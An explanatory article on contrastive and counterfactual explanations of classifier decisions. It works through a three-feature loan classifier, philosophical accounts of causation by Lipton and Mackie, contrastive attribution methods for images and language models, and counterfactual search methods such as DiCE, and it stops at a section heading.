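# Contrastive and Feature-Combination Explanations for Classifier Decisions

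## What contrastive and feature-combination explanations are

A contrastive explanation says why a classifier put an input in one class rather than another. A feature-combination explanation names features that together determine the decision, though none of them would do so alone. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence, a field that tries to make the outputs of automatic systems understandable to the people who build them, check them or are affected by them. The first idea comes from philosophical work on why-questions and the second from work on causation. An explanation is often of both kinds, because the difference between two classes may lie in a combination of features.

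### A classifier small enough to write out

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one class from a fixed list. The description consists of features, such as an animal's number of legs or whether a borrower has a steady income, and each feature has its own range of values. Most trained classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points in the space of all possible inputs where the returned class changes. An attribution scores each individual feature by its contribution to the output.

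For example, a bank might use a classifier with three yes-or-no features to decide on loans. The classifier approves a loan if the applicant has both a steady income and a clean payment record, or if the applicant has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower fails to. If x1, x2 and x3 stand for steady income, a clean record and a guarantor, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule for approval is (x1 AND x2) OR x3. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same function as its worked example. The three features have only eight possible combinations, so the whole classifier fits in a table.

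| Steady income (x1) | Clean record (x2) | Guarantor (x3) | Decision | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | A |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse | B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | |

Applicant A, (0,0,0), has nothing the bank wants. Applicant B, (1,0,0), has a steady income and nothing else. The classifier refuses both.

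With a steady income, A's application would match B's row, (1,0,0), and the classifier would still refuse it. With a clean record instead, it would move to (0,1,0) and be refused again. With both, it would move to (1,1,0) and A would get the loan. A guarantor alone would also get A the loan, while B needs only a clean record or a guarantor. A method that changed one feature at a time would therefore score A's income and record at zero each, even though changing both gets A the loan. It would miss the interaction, which is the part of the output that a group of features produces together but its members do not produce separately. Shapley scores, an attribution method covered in a later section, divide such joint effects among the features involved.

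### Why P rather than Q

A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that he did it because that was where the money was. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) retells the story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. Garfinkel pointed out that the reply explains why Sutton robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. Both questions use the same words but have different unspoken alternatives.

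Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, gave the two parts of the question "Why P rather than Q?" their usual names. P, which happened, is the fact, and Q, which did not, is the foil. For a classifier, the fact is the class it chose and the foil is the class the questioner has in mind instead. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an answer must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q, made up of "a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event" in the history that led to Q not happening.

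Lipton's *Making a Difference* illustrates the condition with the philosopher David Lewis's decision to visit Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Monash's invitation explains this choice, provided that Oxford had not invited him too. If both had invited him, the Monash invitation would still be a cause of his going to Monash, but it would not explain why he went there rather than to Oxford. His wish to be among friends does not explain the choice either, because he had good friends in both places.

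Dennis Temple had objected that contrastive explanations need no separate account. On his view, "Why P rather than Q?" just asks why P happened and Q did not, so when P and Q exclude each other, explaining P should be enough. The objection looks strong for classifiers, because a classifier that returns one class rejects all the others. But if Temple were right, anything that explained why P happened rather than one excluded alternative would also explain why P happened rather than any other. Lipton replies with the example of a race, in which high altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie but not why he beat Williams, if Williams also runs well at altitude.

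*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) illustrates contrastive explanation with a toy classifier of arthropods. In this example, a fly has six legs, five eyes, two wings and no stinger. A beetle differs only in having two eyes, while a bee differs in having four wings and a stinger. So the answer to "why a fly rather than a beetle?" is the number of eyes, and the answer to "why a fly rather than a bee?" is the number of wings and the missing stinger. All three have six legs, so the legs belong in neither answer, however much they contributed to the score for "fly". An attribution for "fly" alone could still include them.

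Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The first finding he lists is that people ask for contrastive explanations even when they do not name the foil. His example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The foil might be leaving the door closed, opening the window, or Michael opening the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor one if it was switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Listeners generally guess the intended foil from context and tone, but a program usually has to ask for it or infer it.

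Much of the support for this finding is philosophical argument, though Miller also cites user studies by Lim and Dey in which people often asked software "Why not ...?" questions. He reports that Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has an implicit foil. They hold that people ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity, to see how something fits into the world, and contrastive ones when something surprises them. That restriction seems fair, but it matters little for classifier decisions, because someone who asks a bank why it refused a loan usually expected to get one.

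Some why-questions compare two actual cases. B might ask why the bank refused her but approved her neighbour, who is in row (1,1,0). Miller separates such "but" questions from "rather than" questions, in which the foil is hypothetical. *Why this and not that?* (2025), which builds a logical framework for contrasts, mentions the same kind of situation, in which two people with similar backgrounds have different credit-risk levels. "But" questions are easier because the two cases can be compared directly. B and her neighbour differ only in the payment record.

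### The foil and the altered input

Lipton admits that his account works well only when there are two actual instances to compare. He writes that the experiment we would like to perform compares an instance with itself in a world where the effect did not occur. This is impossible for a famine or a race, but anyone can do it with a classifier by changing the input and running the classifier again. A specific altered input that the classifier puts in a different class is a counterfactual, and a later section covers how to search for the one that changes the input least.

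The foil, which is an alternative output, is easy to confuse with the counterfactual, which is an altered input. The distinction matters when there are three or more classes. For example, if the fly had a stinger and two more wings, the arthropod classifier should label it a bee. The altered fly is a good counterfactual, but it doesn't answer the question "why not a beetle?"

The distinction nearly disappears when there are only two classes. The only foil for "refused" is "approved", so any change to the input that alters the decision must change it to "approved", and naming the foil doesn't narrow the explanation. Miller reports Lipton's argument that asking "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to asking for all the causes of P, and "why refused rather than approved?" has that form. A loan explanation is short because of what it holds fixed, either the applicant's other features or everything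 she shares with the neighbour who got the loan.

The literature uses the term "contrastive explanation" inconsistently. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, distinguishes contrastive questions ("Why x and not y?") from counterfactual ones ("What if?"). *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) says people often conflate the two, while *ReasonX* (2026) deliberately uses "contrastive explanation" for what most others call a counterfactual. Ignatiev and colleagues use the term for a minimal set of features that can alter the decision if they are free to vary. "Change set" is a clearer name, since such a set need not involve any particular foil.

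*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) distinguishes counterfactual from contrastive explanations for classifiers with yes-or-no features. A set of features is a counterfactual explanation if changing all of them would change the decision. A counterfactual explanation is also contrastive if changing only some of the features would leave the decision as it was. The two definitions are equivalent for a single feature. The classifier would approve B with both a clean record and a guarantor, so that pair is a counterfactual explanation, but it is not a contrastive one because either change alone would have been enough. For A, income and record together meet both definitions.

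### Causes that work only in company

A condition is sufficient for a result if the result always occurs when the condition holds, and necessary if the result never occurs without it. A guarantor is sufficient for approval but not necessary. A steady income is neither, since B has one and is refused, while an applicant with a guarantor can be approved without one. Income still affects who gets a loan, even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

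Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, addressed this puzzle with the example of a house fire that investigators attribute to a short-circuit. They know that the short-circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They also know that it was not sufficient, because there would have been no fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie argued that they mean the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient. He called such a cause an INUS condition, from the initials of "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

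In Mackie's notation, A (here a condition, not the applicant) is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, the formula (AX or Y) is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. The formula matches the loan rule when A is steady income, X is the clean record and Y is the guarantor. So "she got the loan because of her steady income" is an abbreviation, true only if she also has a clean record. Mackie calls a sufficient set of conditions with no redundant part a minimal sufficient condition. The sufficient combinations in a later section apply the same idea to the feature values of one input.

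For an INUS condition to be the cause on a given occasion, Mackie also requires that it was present, that the rest of its package was present, and that no rival package was complete. Income meets these requirements for the neighbour in row (1,1,0). If the neighbour also had a guarantor, a second package would be complete and income would fail the last requirement. Mackie compares cases like this to a man shot through the heart by two bullets from a firing squad at once, where we hesitate to call either bullet the cause of death.

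Applicant A's refusal has the same structure. The classifier refuses anyone who lacks a guarantor and at least one of the other two features, and A lacks all three. Either the missing income or the bad record would have been enough for a refusal when combined with the missing guarantor. Each makes the other redundant, so "we refused you because you have no steady income" fails Mackie's test for A, while "we refused you because of your payment record" passes it for B. A's missing guarantor differs because it belongs to both packages. Mackie's parallel is a cricketer, his team's wicket-keeper and a good batsman, whose injury costs the team both his batting and a vital catch. Either loss alone would have lost the match, but we can still say that the injury caused the defeat.

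Mackie also ties causes to contrasts. He writes that a question such as "what caused this man's skin cancer?" is incomplete until we know the causal field, the range of cases within which the cause has to make a difference. If the question is why the man has cancer now and did not before, exposure to radiation may be the answer. If it is why he has cancer and other men with the same exposure do not, radiation cannot be the answer, because all of them had it. Similarly, if the bank compares only applicants without guarantors, the missing guarantor is no longer part of the explanation, which leaves the payment record for B and the combination of income and payment record for A. With so much held fixed, a short answer can be enough to account for the difference, a benefit Lipton calls "sufficiency on the cheap."

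### True of the classifier, or only convincing

An explanation can name a foil and a combination of features and still be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce sentences that sound right, but nothing guarantees that they describe the classifier. According to the paper, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

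Suppose the bank writes to A that his savings were too low. This sounds plausible because banks care about savings, but this classifier has no savings feature. If the bank instead blamed his lack of a steady income, the harm would be subtler, because the classifier does have that feature. If A found a job because of that letter and applied again, his features would match B's row and he would be refused again.

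Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, define faithfulness more strictly, as the accurate attribution of causality to the model. They add that people can still misread an accurate explanation, because they also read intentions and beliefs into it. For example, when a translation system consistently gives "doctor" a masculine form, a user may think the system believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

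An explanation of the loan classifier can be checked against all eight rows of its table, but language models have no such table. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

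## Choosing the alternative class and scoring what separates it

The loan classifier has only two classes, so the foil is always the other class. When there are more than two, someone has to choose which alternative the explanation will address before scoring the features, because the same feature can be decisive against one foil and irrelevant against another.

### Which class to use as the foil

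The simplest choice is the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score, which a program can find without asking anyone. Wang and Wang (2022) argue in *Why Not Other Classes?* that people usually care about the top two classes. Someone with a photo of an apple pie may wonder why the classifier didn't call it bread pudding, but probably not why it didn't call it Greek salad. This is plausible, although they offer no user data for it. The runner-up also depends on the classifier's scores, so a poor classifier can have a runner-up that no person would have considered.

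If the user names a class, the explanation should use it as the foil, since any other would answer a different question, but this requires an interface that lets people ask. When the classifier has made a mistake, the developer will usually want the correct class as the foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses the correct class this way to find which words led a text classifier to the wrong label. This works for debugging on labelled data, but for most decisions in everyday use, nobody knows the correct class yet.

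A program can also predict which class the user would have chosen and explain why the classifier chose differently. The explanation then addresses their disagreement without the user having to state it. If the prediction is wrong, however, the explanation tells the user why the classifier rejected a class she wouldn't have chosen either. A later section covers an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that used foils predicted this way.

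In fields with written guidelines, the foil can be whatever the guideline prescribes. Suppose the bank's old lending policy was to approve anyone with a steady income. The policy would approve applicant B, who has only a steady income, but the classifier refuses her. A loan officer would be told that the classifier also requires a clean payment record from applicants without a guarantor. This kind of foil suits auditors and professionals who know the guideline, but it is available only when the classifier's decision differs from what the guideline prescribes.

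A random class is usually a poor foil. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) took a photo that an image classifier with 1,000 classes had labelled "bull-mastiff" and computed an explanation for each of the 999 possible foils. Most of them highlighted the dog's face, because the face distinguishes a bull-mastiff from both a golf ball and a minibus. When the foil was a boxer, a similar breed, the explanation highlighted the snout. Random foils are more useful for testing a method. A method that gives the same explanation for the boxer as for the golf ball is probably not contrastive.

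### Subtracting one score from another

Given a foil, the basic method subtracts the foil's score from the fact's score and attributes the difference to the features.

For example, a linear classifier might have classes P, Q and R and yes-or-no features a, b and c. Because the classifier is linear, each feature that is present adds a fixed amount to each class's score, whatever the other features are. The input here has all three features.

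| Feature | Score for P | Score for Q | Score for R | P minus Q | P minus R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| b | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The classifier chooses P. Feature a provides three of P's four points, so an attribution for P alone would rank it first. But a also gives Q three points, so it doesn't contribute to P's lead over Q. That lead comes from b, which adds a point to P and takes one from Q. P's lead over R comes entirely from a, and b contributes nothing. Feature c would get zero in an attribution for P, even though it counts against P in both comparisons.

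The subtraction expresses Lipton's Difference Condition numerically, since whatever supports the fact and the foil equally cancels out. Wang and Wang give another reason to subtract. If a developer adds 5 to feature c's contribution for all three classes, the totals become 9, 7.5 and 6.5. The classifier makes the same decisions whether c is present or absent, because c shifts all three totals together. An attribution for P alone would now rank c first, with 5 points, but the two difference columns would not change.

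Most neural classifiers turn their scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The odds of P against Q are then e to the power of the score difference, so in the example they are e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1.

A neural network's contributions can't be read from a table, so an attribution method has to estimate them. Subtracting gives that method the right quantity to explain, but it doesn't make a bad method accurate. Each feature also still gets its own score, so the explanation can miss an interaction like the one between applicant A's income and payment record.

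### Keeping only the direction that separates two classes

Jacovi and colleagues apply the subtraction inside a neural network. The network first turns a text into a list of numbers, its hidden representation h. A final linear layer has a list of weights for each class, w_P for the fact and w_Q for the foil. It computes a class's score by multiplying each number in h by the matching weight and adding the results, written w_P·h for the fact.

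The difference between the two scores is therefore u·h, where u = w_P − w_Q. The network prefers P to Q exactly when u·h is positive. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both scores, so it cannot affect the choice between them. The method removes all such parts by projecting h onto u:

C(h) = ((u·h) / (u·u)) u

If h is (1, 1, 1) in the three-class example, with one number for each feature, then u is (0, 2, −0.5) and the projection is about (0, 0.71, −0.18). The projection removes feature a but keeps the score difference between P and Q at 1.5. It does not preserve the individual scores or the comparison with R, so each foil needs its own projection.

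To find out which parts of the input matter for the contrast, the method masks words or removes a whole concept, such as gender, from the hidden representation, then measures how the choice between fact and foil changes. The score is P's share of the combined probability of P and Q before the intervention, minus its share afterward. In the example, removing b lowers P's share from 0.82 to 0.38, so b scores 0.44, while a scores zero because removing it doesn't change the share.

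Jacovi and colleagues first tested the method on a model trained on texts with artificial marker words that gave away the label, and the method ranked the markers highest. They then applied it to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had shown that such models tend to answer "follows" when the two sentences share words. The contrastive measure showed that the shared words favored "follows" mainly over "neither". Removing the information about overlap reduced the share of "follows" by 0.433 against "neither" but by only 0.006 against "contradicts".

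The other main test used a classifier that assigns short biographies to 27 professions. Removing gender information had the largest effect on "paralegal rather than attorney", at 0.804, while the next pair, professor and teacher, scored 0.225. In the data, 9 percent of paralegals and 62 percent of attorneys are men. Masking names and pronouns gave similar results. For biographies classified as paralegal, the average effect was 10.5 percentage points against attorney, 1.2 against accountant and 0.02 against composer. For someone looking for discrimination, the contrast is much more useful than an ordinary attribution, which could show that pronouns matter for "paralegal" but not that they matter mainly for telling paralegals from attorneys.

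A low score is harder to interpret because the technique for removing a concept removes only what a linear method can detect, and the analysis covers only the last layer. Even if removing the concept changes nothing, the network may have used it in an earlier layer. The figures are dated, since they describe one model from 2019, but the projection works for any classifier that ends in a linear layer.

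### Heat maps for images

For images, attributions are usually heat maps that colour the pixels by their contribution. Without a contrast, the maps for two classes can be nearly identical. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows this with a photo of a zebra and an elephant. A standard method highlighted both animals, whether the class to be explained was "zebra" or "elephant". The contrastive version highlighted only the zebra for "zebra".

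Prabhushankar and colleagues build on Grad-CAM, a common way of drawing such maps. The last convolutional layer of an image network has many channels, each a coarse map of where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the class score responds to each channel and adds up the channels, weighted by those responses. The contrastive version replaces the class score with the training loss that would result if the foil were the correct label. The gradient of that loss is the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the class scores, minus the gradient of the foil's score. When the fact has nearly all the probability, this is almost the same as the gradient of the fact's score minus the foil's.

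The resulting map for "why a spoonbill rather than a flamingo?" highlights the bird's neck, while ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the body. The method also works for a network that rates image quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The network rated a compressed photo of a lighthouse at 0.58. The map for "why not 0.75?" highlights distortion in the lighthouse, and the map for "why not 1?" also includes the cliff and parts of the sky. These maps look sensible, but the only evidence for them is example images.

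Wang and Wang compared several ways to contrast the fact with all the other classes at once. One is to subtract the plain average of the other classes' attributions, which gives a, b and c scores of 1.5, 1 and −0.5 in the three-class example. Their own method weights each alternative by its softmax probability among the classes other than the fact. Q then gets 73 percent of the weight and R gets 27 percent, and the scores become about 0.81, 1.46 and −0.5. Now b scores highest because Q is the more probable alternative.

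With 200 bird species, subtracting the plain average of the other 199 classes barely changed the maps, because those classes largely cancelled each other out. Subtracting only the runner-up made the maps for the top two classes exact opposites and left out the third class. In one image, the bird's head supported both the first and the third class, and only the weighted version showed that it supported the third more.

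The weighted contrast can be computed by running an ordinary gradient method on the probability of class P instead of its raw score. This works because the gradient of that probability, p, equals p(1 − p) times the weighted contrast of the score gradients. It is worth checking which output an explanation tool uses, because classifiers built in the programming library PyTorch usually output raw scores, and explanation tools often use those by default.

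To test the maps, Wang and Wang blurred the pixels that counted against a class and checked whether the class's probability rose. The network had classified one photo of a black-footed albatross as a northern fulmar, with a probability of 0.731 for the fulmar and 0.221 for the albatross. Blurring based on the ordinary Grad-CAM map for "albatross" lowered the albatross's probability to below 0.05, while blurring based on the weighted map raised it to 0.835. Across the whole bird dataset, the runner-up initially had an average of 0.290 of the top two classes' combined probability. Keeping only the pixels in its favour raised this share to 0.406 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.776 with the weighted version.

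Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with their own code and reproduced the main result, with corresponding figures of 0.288, 0.461 and 0.759. They also found an error in an equation and a wrongly reported setting, and their heat maps had much larger negative areas than the published ones. More importantly, they point out that the result is close to inevitable, because a map computed from the probability will do better in a test that measures the probability. The test therefore confirms that the weighted maps find pixels that affect the choice between classes, but it isn't much evidence that the maps are better explanations.

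Eriksson and colleagues also explain why the original tests only used images on which the runner-up had a probability above 0.1. When one class dominates, the many unlikely alternatives cancel out and the weighted map becomes nearly the same as the ordinary one. On such images, keeping the favourable pixels gave almost identical results for the two methods, 0.979 and 0.981. A confident mistake is such a case, so a developer would do better to contrast the wrong class directly with the correct one.

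Most of this work used convolutional networks such as VGG-16 (2014), and the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The maps did not transfer easily to vision transformers, which can mix information from distant parts of an image in every layer. Eriksson and colleagues found that contrastive Grad-CAM mostly produced nonsense on them. A method that traces the network's attention back to the image worked better, at least on the examples they show.

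### Weight of evidence

A score difference can hide an important distinction. A classifier may prefer flu to a rarer disease because the symptoms point to flu, or just because flu is more common. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, separate the two with an older idea from statistics, the weight of evidence. If e is the evidence and Pr stands for probability, the weight of e in favour of P and against Q is

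log [Pr(e | P) / Pr(e | Q)]

The weight of evidence compares how likely the evidence would be if the class were P with how likely it would be if the class were Q. For example, if a fever is twice as likely with flu as without it, the fever has a weight of log 2 in favour of flu, however common flu is. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of P against Q after seeing the evidence are the log odds beforehand plus the weight of evidence. For a softmax classifier, the log odds after seeing the evidence are the score difference described earlier. If Q is three times as common as P, the log odds start at −1.1, so the evidence needs a weight of 2.6 to produce the difference of 1.5 in the example.

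When there are many classes, the method rules out a group at each step. It might first explain why the symptoms suggest a viral disease and not a bacterial one, and then why they suggest flu and not another viral disease. Halving the remaining classes each time takes about log k steps for k classes. The method suits a user who has no particular alternative in mind, but the program then chooses the contrasts, and the explanation depends on how it groups the classes.

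The weights of separate features add up to the total only if each one takes the earlier features into account. When that is too difficult, the method treats the features as independent within each class, which can give the wrong probability. Suppose all eight rows of the loan classifier's table are equally common, so that it refuses three and approves five. All three refused rows lack a guarantor, compared with one of the five approved rows, so B's missing guarantor has a weight of log 5 in favour of refusal. Her payment record has a weight of log(5/3), and her steady income has log(5/9), which is negative and so favours approval. Together with the starting odds of 3 to 5, these weights make the odds of refusal about 2.8 to 1, or 74 percent. The classifier actually refuses B every time, and the estimate is too low because it ignores interactions between the features.

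Taking the earlier features into account restores the certainty, but the weights then depend on the order of the features. No approved applicant lacks both a clean record and a guarantor, so whichever of these two features comes second gets an infinite weight. An explanation could therefore attribute the decision to B's record or to her missing guarantor, depending only on the order of the list.

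Alvarez-Melis and colleagues found that their estimates improved with more samples and got gradually worse with more features. In this test, though, the classifier and the estimator made the same independence assumption, which was bound to help. They also interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who were using the method on a classifier of news articles. Seven struggled with prior probabilities, and most ignored them or used them wrongly. Two gave wrong answers because they confused negative weights with negative feature values. However, seven correctly answered questions about why the classifier had ruled out certain classes. The 2021 study was small and had no comparison group, but the trouble with priors is a reason to state the base rate in plain words.

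### Language models and reward models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step is a classification in which the classes are the whole vocabulary, so the same subtraction applies. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to study failures on standard benchmarks. They subtract the score of a better token from the score of the wrong one, then trace the difference back to the input with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer.

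One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. A 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instructions had not counted against the comma. The word clearly did count against it in a 4-billion-parameter model of the same family.

Choosing the foil was the hard part for Tan and colleagues. They first found the token at which an answer went wrong, using suggestions from four language models and checks by human annotators. They then required a replacement token that put the answer back on a correct path, and a score difference of more than 1 between the two tokens, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. Only 17 percent of the failures on a benchmark of agent tasks met these conditions, compared with about 20 percent for coding and for following instructions,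 and 41 percent for mathematics. Many failures have no single wrong token with an obvious alternative, so this kind of explanation doesn't cover them.

For most of the usable failures in the first three areas, the researchers could see a likely cause in the input attributions alone, most commonly that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained. One model, for instance, wrote the wrong digit while calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, and no word in the prompt accounts for an arithmetic error like that. On average, masking about two of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to change the wrong choice, which is better evidence than the researchers' own reading of the maps. All the models had fewer than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the largest models.

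Reward models are closer to ordinary classifiers. They score a language model's answers, often so that developers can train it on the scores. Given two answers to the same prompt, they in effect choose the higher-scoring one. If the first answer wins, that outcome is the fact, and the second answer winning is the foil. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) explains such a choice by altering each answer and comparing the altered version with the other original. The alterations that reverse the preference, together with those that don't, indicate what the choice depended on.

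*RewardExplainer* (2026) instead trains a language model to describe what drives the preference, and rewards descriptions that correctly predict how the score will change when the answers change. For one reward model, the trained model's descriptions passed the combined version of this test 48 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for descriptions by GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024.

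## Finding the smallest change that alters the decision

A program can search for a counterfactual instead of scoring features. The counterfactual is usually the input closest to the original that the classifier puts in the foil class, and it may change several features together.

### The search as an optimisation problem

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the search its standard form. They wanted explanations that people could use without knowing how the classifier works. For example, a letter might tell an applicant that the bank refused her on an income of £30,000 but would have approved her on £45,000. To find the second figure, they solve

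min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is a candidate counterfactual, f(x′) is the classifier's output for the candidate, and y′ is the desired output, such as an approval probability of 1. If there are more than two classes, f should be the probability the classifier assigns to the foil.

The first term is the loss, which is zero when the output equals the target and grows as the output moves away from it. The second term is the distance between the candidate and the original. Both are needed because minimizing the distance alone would return the unchanged input, while minimizing the loss alone could return any approved applicant. λ sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance. In practice, the program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to the target.

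In the loan example, let f be 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", and let each changed feature add 1 to the distance. The objective is λ for applicant A's unchanged application, because the output misses the target by 1. Adding a guarantor brings the objective to 1, because it changes one feature and the output then matches the target. The candidate with the lowest objective is therefore the unchanged application when λ is below 1 and the application with a guarantor when λ is above 1.

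The formula resembles the one for training a classifier, except that the search adjusts the input and keeps the classifier's weights fixed. The gradient methods used for training therefore work here too, provided that the output changes smoothly with the input. They would not work on the loan classifier, whose output jumps from 0 to 1, but its table is short enough to search row by row. Gradient methods can also get stuck at a point that no small step improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

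The squared loss keeps penalising a candidate that has already crossed the decision boundary, so it can lead to larger changes than the decision requires. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) describes a tool, DiCE, that instead uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the raw score for the desired class. This loss is zero once s reaches 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.73, so changing the input further does not reduce it.

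### The distance measure decides which reason is given

Five of the seven ways to change A's application would get him the loan. The table gives their distances from his original application under two measures. The first adds 1 for every change, and the second adds 2 for a steady income, 1 for a clean record and 5 for a guarantor.

| Change to A's application | New input | Every change costs 1 | Income 2, record 1, guarantor 5 |
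|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | (0,0,1) | 1 | 5 |
| Income and record | (1,1,0) | 2 | 3 |
| Record and guarantor | (0,1,1) | 2 | 6 |
| Income and guarantor | (1,0,1) | 2 | 7 |
| All three | (1,1,1) | 3 | 8 |

If all changes count equally, the bank would tell A that he was refused because he has no guarantor. If adding a guarantor counts as a larger change than the other two combined, the bank would instead tell him that he lacks both a steady income and a clean record. Both explanations are true of the same classifier.

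Neither answer contains an unnecessary change, but each of the last three rows does, because the guarantor alone would have been enough. So "minimal" can mean that no part of the change would be enough on its own, or that no other change is smaller, and anyone who calls a change minimal should specify which meaning they intend.

With numerical features, the choice of units matters too. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

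d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The MAD is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. Dividing by it reduces the penalty for changing a feature that varies widely between people. Absolute differences also tend to produce counterfactuals that change few features. Suppose two features affect the score almost equally. With squared differences, changing both by 1 gives a distance of 1 + 1 = 2, while changing only one of them by 2 gives 4, so the search spreads the change across both. With absolute differences, both options give 2, so if one feature affects the score even slightly more, the search changes only that feature.

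Wachter and colleagues showed this effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With squared differences in raw units, the counterfactual raised his grade average to an absurd 8.4 and his exam score only to 20.6. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in them adds little to the distance. Scaling each feature by its standard deviation gave a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With the MAD formula, his grade average stayed at 2.7 and his exam score rose to 34.9. The student would therefore be told that either his grades or his exam score had held him back, depending on the formula.

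A formula based on the data can't measure how hard a change is for a particular person. Mothilal and colleagues point out that a new educational degree is hard to get, however common degrees are in the data. For features with categories instead of numbers, DiCE counts any change as 1 and lets users set their own weights. The difficulty scores of 5, 2 and 1 for A's application would have to come from someone who knows about borrowers.

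### Fewer changes and several answers

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that minimise the number of changed features, a property called sparsity, from those that minimise the overall size of the change. These goals can conflict when either one large rise in income or small improvements to five features would alter the decision. The single change is easier to read but may be too large to achieve.

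Sparsity is hard to optimise with gradients because each feature's contribution to the number of changed features jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the feature moves. DiCE therefore leaves sparsity out of the optimisation and modifies the finished counterfactuals so that they change fewer features.

A single counterfactual may also be useless to the person who gets it, for example if A knows nobody who would act as guarantor. DiCE therefore searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k at once, by minimising

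(1/k) Σ loss(c_i) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(c_i, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms are the average loss and the average distance from the original. The third rewards diversity using det(K), the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries K_ij = 1 / (1 + d(c_i, c_j)). The determinant gets larger as the counterfactuals get less alike. For two counterfactuals at distance d, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is zero if they are identical.

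DiCE measures the distance between yes-or-no inputs as the share of features that differ. For A, one possible set contains the guarantor alone, (0,0,1), and the guarantor with a clean record, (0,1,1). Another contains the guarantor alone and income and record together, (1,1,0). In both sets, the average distance from A's application is 1/2. But the inputs in the first set differ from each other in one feature out of three, which gives a determinant of 7/16, while those in the second differ in all three, which gives 3/4. The diversity term therefore selects the second set, which includes both of A's real options.

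In tests on bail, income and credit data, Mothilal and colleagues found that DiCE produced much more diverse sets of counterfactual examples than earlier methods. To check how much such a set conveys about the classifier's behaviour, they used a simple program that gives a new input the label of its nearest example. Near the original input, this program matched the classifier about as accurately as LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. The program is a reasonable stand-in for a careful reader, though actual readers may generalise from examples differently.

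### Changes nobody can make and inputs nobody has

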